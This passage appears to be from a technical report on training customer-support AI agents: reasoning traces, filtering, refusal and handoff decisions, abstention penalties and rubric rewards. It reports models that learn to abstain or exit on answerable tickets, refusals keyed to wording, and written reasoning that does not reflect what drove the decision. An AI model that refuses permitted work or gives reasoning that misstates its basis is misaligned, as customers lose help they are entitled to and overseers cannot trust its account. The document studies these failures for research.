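Developers can also filter the explanations afterward. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) keeps an explanation only if it leads the model being trained to the right answer. This removes incoherent explanations but not ones that leak the answer, since a trace that hints heavily at the fraud team would pass easily. For triage, it is more informative to check whether independent experts reach the same answer. If experts or strong models given the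 same records but not the label never arrive at "fraud team", developers should change the target, perhaps to a handoff, instead of looking for a better explanation.

### How many traces, and how much filtering?

Adding more traces can make a model worse. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) cites earlier evidence of this for uncurated reasoning data. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 1,181 records of long agent tasks, with and without filtering by rejection sampling. The average benchmark score was 0.421 with filtering and 0.205 without, which was worse than before training.

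The filter can accept near matches. *Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-aware Rejection Sampling* (2025) kept traces whose predictions were close to laboratory measurements, because requiring zero error favored outliers and made the traces less varied. Training on these traces gave better accuracy than training on every sample, with about 15 times fewer traces. For ticket priority, a developer could similarly accept a trace that ends one level away from the recorded value.

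*Hint Tuning* (2026) seems to point in the opposite direction. A model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, while one trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3%. That gap is just two of AIME's 30 problems, but on another competition, HMMT 2025, the gap was 20 points (53.3% against 33.3%). The filter had removed more than half of the traces, including a disproportionate share of the long attempts at hard problems, so the smaller set was easier as well as more correct.

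These findings are consistent if a filter's effect depends mainly on what it removes. Dropping traces with invented facts is likely to help, but dropping every trace whose answer doesn't match the label also removes difficult tickets, where the model most needs examples. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) supports deliberately choosing difficult and varied examples. Its method, which selects them using only the opening tokens of each trace, beat other selection methods by up to 1.7% on medical and mathematical benchmarks.

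Filtering can't make up for too little data, though. At the bank, Stoianov and colleagues found that models trained on 10% or 25% of their teacher trajectories failed to keep tool calls in a valid format and got stuck repeating them. Using all of the unfiltered data instead of half cut the judge's flag rate for text answers by about eight points, while filtering cut it by about six.

### Drafts, critiques and recovery from mistakes

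The bank's teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Stoianov and colleagues had no access to its internal reasoning, so they made it show some of its work in the output. Before every reply or clarifying question, the teacher wrote a draft, a critique of the draft for unsupported claims and overlooked rules, and a final version. For the payroll ticket, the draft might promise that the second charge will be refunded on Sunday. The critique would point out that the second item is a hold and that the service rules forbid promising refunds. The final version would explain that the hold lapses on Sunday.

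This step made the teacher's answers a little safer but a little less useful. Over three runs, the share of text answers that were flagged fell from 17.5% to 15.8% (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 0.6 to 3.3 points). The share of outcomes that met the customer's need also fell, from 86.0% to 82.9%. The teacher still answered about 71% of conversations in text, so the drop in flagged answers did not come from answering less often. Perhaps the critique did more to remove content than to add what the customer still needed to know.

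Stoianov and colleagues then removed trajectories whose answers the judge had flagged and those that never reached an outcome. The filtering left 8,178 trajectories and changed how often the trained model answered, asked or exited.

Clean examples don't teach a model how to recover from a mistake. In about 5–7% of cases, the student repeated a tool call that had returned nothing, even after receiving a system message that it had already made that call. To fix this, Stoianov and colleagues took trajectories in which the first call returned nothing and inserted two more identical calls, then the rejection message that the production system would give. They masked the inserted calls from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the student sees those calls in its context but learns to produce only what comes after them.

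In one version of these examples, the agent exits after the rejection, and in the other it carries on as the teacher originally did. When recovery examples made up 5% of the data, the judge flagged 19.5% of text answers from the model that learned to exit and 23.4% from the model that learned to carry on. These figures compare answer quality, not the number of repeated calls, so they don't show which version is better at stopping the loops.

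### Learning strategies from top operators

Gao and colleagues relied more on human expertise in OlaMind, their method for training customer-service models at ByteDance. They selected dialogues from operators with high resolution rates and five-star ratings, and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reconstruct the thinking and service strategy behind the operators' replies. They told it to write strategies that would apply to other cases, such as when to comfort a customer or clarify a request.

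This also explains a known answer, because R1 was given what the operator had written. Keeping the strategies general reduces the risk, since they contain fewer facts that only the operator knew. The reconstructed reasoning also served only to train an intermediate model, Zero-Think, which wrote its own traces for the next stage. General-purpose models wrote replies for those traces, and rejection sampling kept the good ones. The traces and replies were then rewritten in response to quality feedback, and supervised fine-tuning on the results produced the Cold-Start model.

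Two stages of reinforcement learning followed, both using GRPO. The first rewarded service quality, compliance with service rules, correct tool use and performance on a rubric written for each example. Gao and colleagues used the best outputs from that stage to fine-tune a fresh model, which they call Re-Cold-Start. The second stage then added penalties for risky statements and hallucinations. For Qwen3-8B, the results on their benchmark, OlaBench, were:

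| Model | Overall score | Business-risk rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.1 | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| Zero-Think | 58.5 | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| Cold-Start | 65.3 | 15.0% | 50.3% |
| After the first RL stage | 72.2 | 15.8% | 45.3% |
| Re-Cold-Start | 68.7 | 18.4% | 46.2% |
| After the second RL stage | 76.1 | 12.1% | 28.2% |

Business risk covers replies that admit the company's liability, promise too much, misstate the assistant's role or insult someone. Both rates come from past sessions that experts picked out for potential safety problems, so they are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

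By the Cold-Start stage, the model made far fewer risky statements than the original, but it hallucinated more. The same happened with the other two base models, and in one of them the hallucination rate rose from 23.7% to 43.9%. This is probably because the quality feedback covered empathy, natural wording, understanding of the request and similar qualities, and a reply can do well on all of those while being false. The rate fell well below its starting point only in the second RL stage, which penalized hallucinations directly.

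Gao and colleagues also compared different sources of reasoning, apparently with an undisclosed commercial model as the base. Fine-tuning on operators' replies without reasoning gave a risk rate of 39.5% and a hallucination rate of 28.1%. With reasoning that R1 wrote from the customer's side of the task alone, the rates were 27.2% and 40.1%. The finished OlaMind model had much lower rates, 8.7% and 19.7%, but it had also gone through reinforcement learning, so its Cold-Start version is a fairer comparison. That version's rates were 11.1% and 43.9%. The operators' strategies therefore seem to have helped with risk but not with hallucination.

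### Does reasoning help with classification?

Reasoning costs time and money, and for plain labels it may not be worth it. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared direct answers with several ways of prompting models to reason on five text classification datasets. Simple step-by-step reasoning typically improved large models by 1% to 3%. Results for small models varied widely:

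- On news topics, it raised GPT-4o mini's F1 from 82.8 to 86.7, but on question types it lowered the same model's F1 from 85.4 to 84.0.
- On sarcasm, it raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 32.0 to 53.0 and lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 62.1 to 52.2.

A more elaborate method, which explores a tree of alternative lines of thought, cut GPT-4o mini's score on news topics to 48.0. Many of the reasoning methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

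These tests used prompting rather than training, on short texts with no records to consult. Routing a ticket from its wording alone is a similar task, so a trace may add little there. Diagnosing the payroll ticket is different because it requires looking up the second "charge" to see that it is a hold. A sensible default is to write traces for diagnoses and decisions, and to train on simple category labels without traces unless held-out tickets show a benefit.

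The bank's agent also has to look things up, and reasoning clearly helped it. Stoianov and colleagues took the final agent, which they had trained with GRPO, and changed only the number of tokens it could spend on reasoning:

| Reasoning limit | Text answers flagged | Outcomes that met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 15.3% | 58.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 12.7% | 74.1% |
| 3,000 tokens | 10.3% | 73.1% |
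| 5,000 tokens | 8.6% | 71.5% |
| No limit | 8.4% | 73.5% |

They deployed the agent with the 5,000-token limit, partly because removing the limit made the longest conversations considerably longer. The exact limit probably matters less than the table suggests. With a limit of either 3,000 or 5,000, about 99% of conversations used fewer than 2,000 tokens in total, so raising the limit could have directly affected very few of them. The drop from 10.3% to 8.6% may be mostly chance. The agent had been allowed to reason throughout its training, so switching reasoning off put it in unfamiliar conditions. A model trained from the start to answer directly might do better than the agent did in the first row.

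### Does a trace show what drove the decision?

The bank's test shows that reasoning changed the agent's answers, but the reasons an agent writes down may differ from what determined its answer. A triage model might choose the login team because the message contains the words "locked out", then explain the choice with a careful paragraph about the account records.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its decision. In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025), a model sometimes gave sensible reasoning and then chose the wrong label. To save time, OlaMind's deployed model writes its reply before its reasoning, and the company can cut the reasoning off. Gao and colleagues report that this made the Qwen3-8B version about twice as fast with negligible loss of quality. Training on reasoning may have improved such a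 model, but reasoning written after a reply can't have influenced that reply.

Support managers should therefore not treat a trace as a log of how the model reached its decision, and neither should developers who monitor reasoning during training. They can learn more by changing the evidence. For the payroll ticket, they could replace the pending hold with a settled charge and rerun the model to see whether the diagnosis changes. If the model still describes a hold, it was not relying on the record that its trace cites. If the diagnosis changes but the route stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the lock alone might justify sending the ticket to the login team. Developers would then need to remove the lock as well and run the model a third time.

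## Examples of refusing, asking and handing off

Training examples also have to cover tickets that the model shouldn't answer in full. Datasets often group them under one label, such as "refusal" or "unanswerable", although the reasons and the right responses differ. Five variants of the payroll ticket, all with the same account records as before, illustrate these differences.

| Reason | What the customer writes | Right outcome |
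|---|---|---|
| Forbidden by service rules | "Promise me a refund for the second charge" | Answer, but only within the rules: explain the hold and when it lapses, and promise nothing |
| Unsupported by available evidence | "Was it me who typed those passwords?" | Say that the available records don't show this, and hand off if an operator could look it up |
| Beyond the agent's authority | "Unlock my account" | Hand off, with the diagnosis attached |
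| Too ambiguous to answer | "I need this fixed before Friday" | Ask whether the customer needs to sign in or needs the held money |
| Harmful | "It's my ex-husband's account. How do I get past the identity check?" | Refuse, and point to the official process for disputes over an account |

A model that learns one response for all five will get most of them wrong. If it says "I can't help with that" to the refund request, it withholds an explanation that the rules allow. If it hands off the ambiguous ticket, an operator has to ask a question that the agent could have asked. The reason the agent can't complete a request also matters to the company. Access to the login history would let the agent answer the password question, and a new tool would let it unlock accounts, but neither would clarify what "this" means in the ambiguous ticket. Developers should therefore record the reason in its own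 field, next to the outcome.

Stoianov and colleagues tell the bank's agent not to hand off a question just because it is hard, if the agent can still answer it from its sources.

Ambiguity is easy to miss because a model can always pick one reading and carry on. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), when models answered questions with missing context, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Cautious wording was no substitute for asking, because wrong answers to these questions contained a hedge about as often as wrong answers to fully specified ones.

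### Refusing only part of a request

The refund ticket calls for a partial refusal, which OpenAI has trained models to give. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) replaced a choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, graders scored each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward was the product of the two scores.

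Suppose we scored replies to the refund ticket by the same rule, but replaced safety with compliance with the service rules. Promising a refund would break those rules and earn zero, however pleased the customer was. A flat refusal such as "I can't discuss refunds" might earn 0.1, because it complies fully but barely helps. A clear explanation of the hold, which complies and helps, might earn 0.8.

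Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on otherwise matched models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. But on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior, the automatic grader found slightly more unsafe responses from the new model, though they were generally less severe.

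### Contrast pairs

A model can learn to refuse, ask or hand off based on the wrong feature of a ticket. If most of the handoffs in the training data come from angry customers, the model may learn to hand off tickets because the customer is angry. A contrast pair guards against this with two tickets, one answerable and one not, that differ only in the fact that should decide the outcome.

For the payroll customer, both tickets could contain the same message, "I'm locked out and payroll is due on Friday", so the model can't use the wording to choose between answering and handing off. In one, the records show that the lock lifts automatically after an hour, so the agent should answer. In the other, only an operator can lift the lock, so the agent should hand off. A second pair could use the same records but change the message from "I need this fixed" to "I need to sign in", so the agent no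 longer has a reason to ask a question.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of what happens without such training. They sent OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound. The model answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. It responded to the apparent intent of the wording, although the information was equally dangerous either way.

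Developers can also change the rule without changing the ticket. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Capital One to check messages against rules supplied with each request. They paired each message with rules on its own topic and rules on other topics, so the same message could break one rule and comply with another. They also controlled the proportion of violations so that the model couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict. The model reached an F1 of 88.2% on rules from 20 categories excluded from training. A support model trained this way might cope better when the company changes its refund rules.

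Old tickets seldom come in matched pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable ticket, so developers have to make the pairs by editing a record and having an expert confirm the new outcome. The edits must not introduce a pattern that gives the outcome away. For example, if every unanswerable ticket has an empty field where the answerable one has a value, the model can learn to look for empty fields. Both tickets in a pair should be on the same side of the train-test split. A test should count a pair as correct only if the model gets both tickets right. Otherwise, a model that answers every ticket would score 50%.

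### Measuring both errors

A model can answer when it shouldn't and decline when it should answer. One accuracy figure hides the balance between the two. Suppose a test has 800 tickets that the agent should answer and 200 that it shouldn't:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, of the 800 it should answer | 790 | 640 |
| Answered, of the 200 it should not | 120 | 10 |
| Right decisions overall | 87% | 83% |
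| Answers when it should not | 60% | 5% |
| Declines when it should answer | 1% | 20% |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but it answers most of the tickets it shouldn't. Model B rarely does that, but it sends 160 answerable tickets elsewhere. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

The two rates don't measure every kind of mistake. A model may be right to answer but answer incorrectly, or be right to decline but hand off when it should have asked a question. A table comparing expected and chosen outcomes shows the second kind of mistake, and developers can break the table down by the five reasons.

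### When is an answer worth the risk?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$, and a handoff earns $h$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. That is more than the handoff earns when

$$p - c(1-p) > h, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c+h}{1+c}.$$

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 ($c = 4$) and a handoff scores 0, the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If a handoff scores 0.2, the threshold rises to 84%. If operators are so busy that each handoff loses half a point ($h = -0.5$), the threshold falls to 70%.

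When a wrong answer and a handoff get the same score, $h = -c$ and the threshold is zero. The model does best by answering every ticket, even when it has only a 5% chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring is a main reason why models still invent facts after post-training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose that tests state their threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 80%, this gives the same penalty of 4.

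The value $h$ applies to handoffs made out of caution when an answer was possible. When only an operator can unlock the account, a handoff is correct and should get the full point.

The same arithmetic can show when to ask. Suppose the agent thinks it 60% likely that the payroll customer needs to sign in and 40% likely that she needs the money. With $c = 4$, guessing scores 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 on average. If asking loses 0.1 points for the delay but raises the chance of a correct answer to 95%, it scores 0.95 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.65 on average, which is also better than a handoff worth 0.2.

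### Training a model to hold back

Telling a model about the penalty may not be enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, that is a loss of about nine points per question, whereas a model that always abstained would have scored zero.

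Mohamadi and colleagues had more success putting the penalty into the reward. They trained a small model on competition mathematics with different penalties. The last column below applies the payroll example's values, $c = 4$ and $h = 0$, to their results.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average score at $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 89% | 11.4% | Almost none | 0.43 |
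| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | 0.63 |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.52 |

The small penalty nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by about one point. The large penalty lost roughly three correct answers for each wrong answer it prevented, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate credit for abstaining could cut wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

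Training can also make a model abstain too often. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made Mohamadi and colleagues' model abstain on everything. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap", in which a model learns to abstain early in training, before it has explored enough correct answers.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can learn to abstain on almost every question. If hard questions bring the average reward for answering below the reward for abstaining, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on easy questions. Once the model almost always abstains, it gets almost no reward signal that answering easy questions is better. Many training methods also penalize a model for drifting from its original behavior, but the penalty's effect on the decision to answer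 fades at the same rate as the reward signal.

They tested this on 500 questions that a small model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, although it was still right 94–97% of the time when they forced it to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. A developer could easily miss the collapse, because the average reward rises toward zero as the model stops losing points.

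These were trivia questions in a mix that Che and colleagues had designed so that answering everything would score worse than answering nothing. A support team can check for the same problem before training. With $c = 4$ and $h = 0$, it occurs if the model is right on less than 80% of the training tickets. The team could then lower the penalty or add more tickets that the model can answer.

Standard GRPO can cancel out the larger penalty for wrong answers, because it divides each reply's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight replies hand off and score 0. The eighth reply's normalized score is −2.65 if it is a wrong answer scoring −4, and +2.65 if it is a correct answer scoring 1. The penalty and the reward now have equal weight, so when answers are this rare, training pushes the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right,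 instead of 80%. Stoianov and colleagues left out the division, which avoids this problem.

Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, rather than let it choose to abstain. Training rewards both correctness and accurate confidence, and the developer applies the confidence threshold only after deployment. In the small model, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and the share of questions above the threshold from 47% to about 80%. The method suits uncertain facts better than questions of authority, since being confident doesn't authorize the agent to unlock an account.

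A trained model can also answer more than the formula predicts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave correct answers and expressions of uncertainty a score of 1, and wrong answers 0. That puts the threshold at 100%, so a model that only maximized its score would abstain whenever it might be wrong. But the trained model abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, probably because training also kept it close to its original behavior. Developers can use the formula to set rewards, but they still have to measure the threshold the model ends up with.

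### How many examples should be refusals?

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning on mathematics made models more likely to answer questions that have no answer. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training mix restored much of the models' caution with little loss of accuracy, but a 50% share could hurt performance on ordinary problems.

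Ten percent is a reasonable starting point for an experiment, but a support team also needs enough examples of each outcome. The bank's 8,178 filtered teacher trajectories were 69.0% answers, 16.5% exits, 10.3% clarifying questions and 4.2% handoffs. Only about 340 handoffs had to cover every situation that calls for one.

### Letting a separate model decide

A company can also leave the decision to a second model. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built partly by the same people as the bank's agent. One model proposes the next step in an operator's software, such as clicking a button or sending a message. At first, operators accept or correct each step that affects the customer. A second model, the critic, learns from those decisions to estimate whether an operator would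 accept a proposed step. The system then carries out steps that affect the customer only when the critic's score is above a threshold, and otherwise passes control to an operator.

The developers set the threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the automated steps, for example 90%. In a test with about 15,500 customers per group, the system cut operators' active time per customer by 39%, with no significant change in reviewers' ratings of the resolution. It completed 45% of sessions without an operator, though that includes sessions where the customer stopped replying.

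Operators' decisions are an imperfect guide to correctness. Borovkov and colleagues studied 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37.2% had been acceptable, for example because the operator only wanted a softer tone. Another 6.9% reflected limits of the system, such as when a case required a phone call or the model couldn't see an image. A critic trained on rejections without grades or reasons learns to treat differences in taste, missing tools and factual errors alike. Borovkov and colleagues suggest collecting graded labels or standard reasons for rejection instead.

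### How filtering taught the bank's agent to leave

Developers can change how often a model declines without meaning to. When Stoianov and colleagues removed teacher trajectories with flagged answers, the agent trained on the rest made fewer flagged statements but also answered less often:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers flagged | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Conversations answered in text | 70.5% | 60.2% |
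| Exits | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Handoffs | 11.1% | 11.0% |

As a share of all conversations, flagged answers fell from 13.7% to 8.2% and unflagged answers from 56.8% to 52.0%, so the agent gave up nearly as many good answers as bad ones.

The filter removed only flawed text answers, so exits and handoffs became a larger share of what remained. That probably explains only part of the ten-point drop in the agent's share of answers. If the judge flagged about 16% of the teacher's answers, as it did on the benchmark, removing them would lower the share of answers in the training data by only about four points. The filter may also have removed many of the harder answerable conversations, leaving the agent mainly with examples of exits for similar tickets.

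The usual measure of helpfulness did not reveal the problem. The share of outcomes that met the customer's need rose from 78.3% to 80.4%. The judge used for this measure checks for irrelevant answers, bad questions, ignored requests for an operator and unacknowledged frustration. An unnecessary exit can easily pass because it contains no answer or question. It would be safer to replace each flawed answer with a corrected one, or at least to compare the mix of outcomes before and after filtering.

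### Credit for honest refusals and handoffs

In reinforcement learning, Stoianov and colleagues had to give some credit for declining without making it an easy way to earn reward. Their reward combines factual precision with coverage of the operator's verified claims. An honest refusal covers few of those claims, so it would normally score badly. They therefore count coverage as at least 50% when a simple rule identifies a reply as an honest refusal of an unanswerable request. They also cap precision at 0.6 for any reply without factual claims, including a pure clarifying question, so that empty replies don't score too well.

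The rules for rewarding handoffs and exits are stricter. Either can earn a reward if the customer's latest message contains words that suggest a request for an operator. Otherwise, it qualifies only if the conversation requires nothing from the knowledge base and none of the agent's sampled attempts looked up customer data. An unjustified handoff earns zero, and an eligible one earns less if another attempt at the same conversation produced a better-scoring text reply.

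This test discourages the agent from handing off to avoid work, but it also penalizes some correct handoffs. Suppose a customer disputes a rejected bonus, and the agent checks the application and finds that only an operator can reconsider the decision. Under its instructions, the agent should hand off. But because it looked up the records, the handoff gets no credit unless the customer used words that suggest asking for an operator. The same rule would apply to an agent that handed the payroll customer's lock to an operator after reading her account.

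The final agent answered more of the benchmark conversations in text than the teacher did (88.9% versus about 71%), but it met the customer's need less often. Other parts of the reward also encouraged answers, so the handoff test may be only part of the cause. Developers could reduce the problem by having experts label a sample of conversations with the correct outcome and the reason for it, then giving full credit for a handoff whenever that is the labeled outcome.

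## Writing the rubric

An expert can label the payroll ticket as one to hand off, but that label doesn't settle what the accompanying message should tell the customer. To reward good messages, developers need a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the standard formula for turning a judge's verdicts on the criteria into a score:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

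Here $x$ is the ticket, $y$ the reply, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues word criteria about faults as things to avoid, so a reply earns the credit by not committing the fault. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. Grading by exact match against a recorded label is the special case with a single criterion.

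### Scoring two replies

Suppose the payroll ticket arrives on a Tuesday and the agent can't unlock accounts. Reply A is short and factual:

> We've charged you once. The second item is a hold, which will lapse on Sunday. I'm passing your locked account to a colleague who can verify your identity and unlock it.

Reply B is warmer:

> I'm so sorry, and I know payroll on Friday can't wait! We'll refund the second charge, and a colleague will unlock your account.

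| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the second item is a hold, not a charge | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says that the hold lapses on Sunday | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Passes the lock to a person who can lift it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks whether the customer needs to sign in or needs the held money | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the Friday deadline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids promising a refund | 5 | 5 | 0 |
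| Avoids guessing who typed the wrong passwords | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 21 | 9 |

Reply A scores 21/25 = 0.84 and Reply B scores 9/25 = 0.36. Reply B's score seems high for a reply that misinforms the customer and breaks the service rules. Even an empty reply would score 8/25 = 0.32, because it commits neither fault.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, uses a different formula. It subtracts points for faults, divides by the weight of the positive criteria alone (17 here) and raises any negative result to zero. Under this formula, Reply A scores 13/17 = 0.76, Reply B scores 1/17 = 0.06 and the empty reply scores 0.

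For GRPO, the choice of formula matters less than you might expect from these numbers, because both formulas rank the replies to any one ticket the same way. They differ only in scale and starting point, unless a score would fall below zero and is set to zero. For example, a reply that mentions Friday, promises a refund and blames the customer for the failed logins scores 0.04 under the standard formula, well below the empty reply. Under Rao and Callison-Burch's formula, both score 0, so training doesn't favor the empty reply over the harmful one.

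### Does training on rubrics work?

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. For each question, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, labeling each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

They compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and a program applies the formula, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the reply and the whole rubric, then gives one rating from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation lets developers see which criteria lowered a reply's score. Implicit aggregation needs no hand-set weights, and the judge can consider how the criteria interact.

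Implicit aggregation did best overall. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, it beat a judge's 1–10 rating without a rubric by up to a relative 31%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. Some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly, since GPT-4o mini judged the replies in both training and testing. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem.

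A further experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

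Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by almost eight points. Turning that answer into a rubric added about four more. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer did no better than the reference answer alone.

The gap between the physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones is too small to mean much, because what appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another. In the other experiment, removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. The choice of criteria therefore seems to matter more than their exact weights. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls had no effect because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes another model will make.

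Later work changed who checks the criteria, when developers write them and what they reward. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research, describe several examples:

- RLR³ sends each criterion to either a deterministic verifier or an LLM judge. For the payroll ticket, a program could check that the reply names the right day, while a judge decides whether it explains the hold.
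- OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training by comparing the model's current answers with those of a reference model. A fixed rubric stops being useful once every answer meets it.
- SRaR links each criterion to the reasoning step that satisfied it, so training can reward that step instead of the whole answer.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) generated questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model received only the question, while the judge also received the source passage. After training, the model earned 71.7% of the available credit on held-out questions. Giving the judge extra information makes sense for a model that should know science, but it would be risky in customer support. A judge with access to records that the agent never opened would reward lucky guesses about a customer's account.

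### Choosing and weighting the criteria

Yes-or-no criteria are the easiest to apply, but they give no partial credit. Bhattarai and colleagues let the judge award any part of a criterion's weight, so "the hold will lapse in a few days" might earn 1.5 of the 3 points for giving the date. This provides a more informative training signal early on, when most replies are only partly right.

But judges may apply the levels inconsistently. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion and 38–58% of the time on the four graded ones, where it was within one level 85–93% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence because it includes only one yes-or-no criterion, and chance produces more matches when there are two options. Still, developers can often give partial credit without levels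 by splitting a criterion, for example into "says that the hold will lapse" and "says that it lapses on Sunday".

Each criterion should contain one requirement. If a criterion read "explains the hold and passes on the lock", the judge would have no clear verdict for Reply B, which does only one of the two. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit also uses a separate call to the judge for each criterion, so that an impression of the tone is less likely to affect the verdict on the facts. Grading eight sampled replies to the payroll ticket on seven criteria therefore takes 56 calls instead of eight.

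Having several criteria also reduces the effect of judge errors. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the error in the total score is the variance for one criterion divided by

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

For the payroll rubric, this is 625/103, or about 6.1, so the seven unequal criteria reduce noise about as well as six equal ones. The reduction is probably smaller in practice because errors tend to occur together. A judge that misreads Reply B's promise of a refund could get both the hold and the refund criteria wrong.

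Splitting can also go too far. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that on tasks where completeness matters, a judge with a detailed rubric does better when it grades the answer as a whole. Adding up separate verdicts also ignores dependencies between criteria. For example, a careless judge might give credit for the date in "your refund will arrive on Sunday". The rubric should award those three points only if the reply also identifies the second item as a hold.

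A criterion about a fault has to describe the fault itself if its weight is negative ("promises a refund"), and describe avoiding the fault if its weight is positive. Published rubrics sometimes mix these up. One of Gao and colleagues' examples for OlaMind gives a weight of −2 to an instruction not to make absolute promises. Their judge reads the whole list and can work out what the criterion means, but a program that applied the formula literally would deduct points from every reply that followed the instruction.

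Developers also have to decide how much of a rubric to reuse across tickets. General criteria such as "is concise" are easy to write, but no general list would include the fact that this customer's second item is a hold. Gunjal and colleagues tried using the same four criteria for every question (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness), and these worked less well than question-specific ones. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, some possible measure of true quality has no correlation with the resulting scores. This is a worst case and doesn't show that a support team's own list would fail. A sensible compromise is to share the criteria that come from service rules, such as the ban on promising refunds, and to write the factual ones for each ticket.

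Weights should reflect the harm or benefit to the customer, but GRPO doesn't necessarily preserve those priorities. It only compares sampled replies with each other, so a criterion that all eight replies meet has no effect on training for that ticket. As the model learns to meet the heavily weighted criteria, the lightly weighted ones account for more of the remaining differences, and training may end up focusing on minor criteria such as whether replies acknowledge the deadline.

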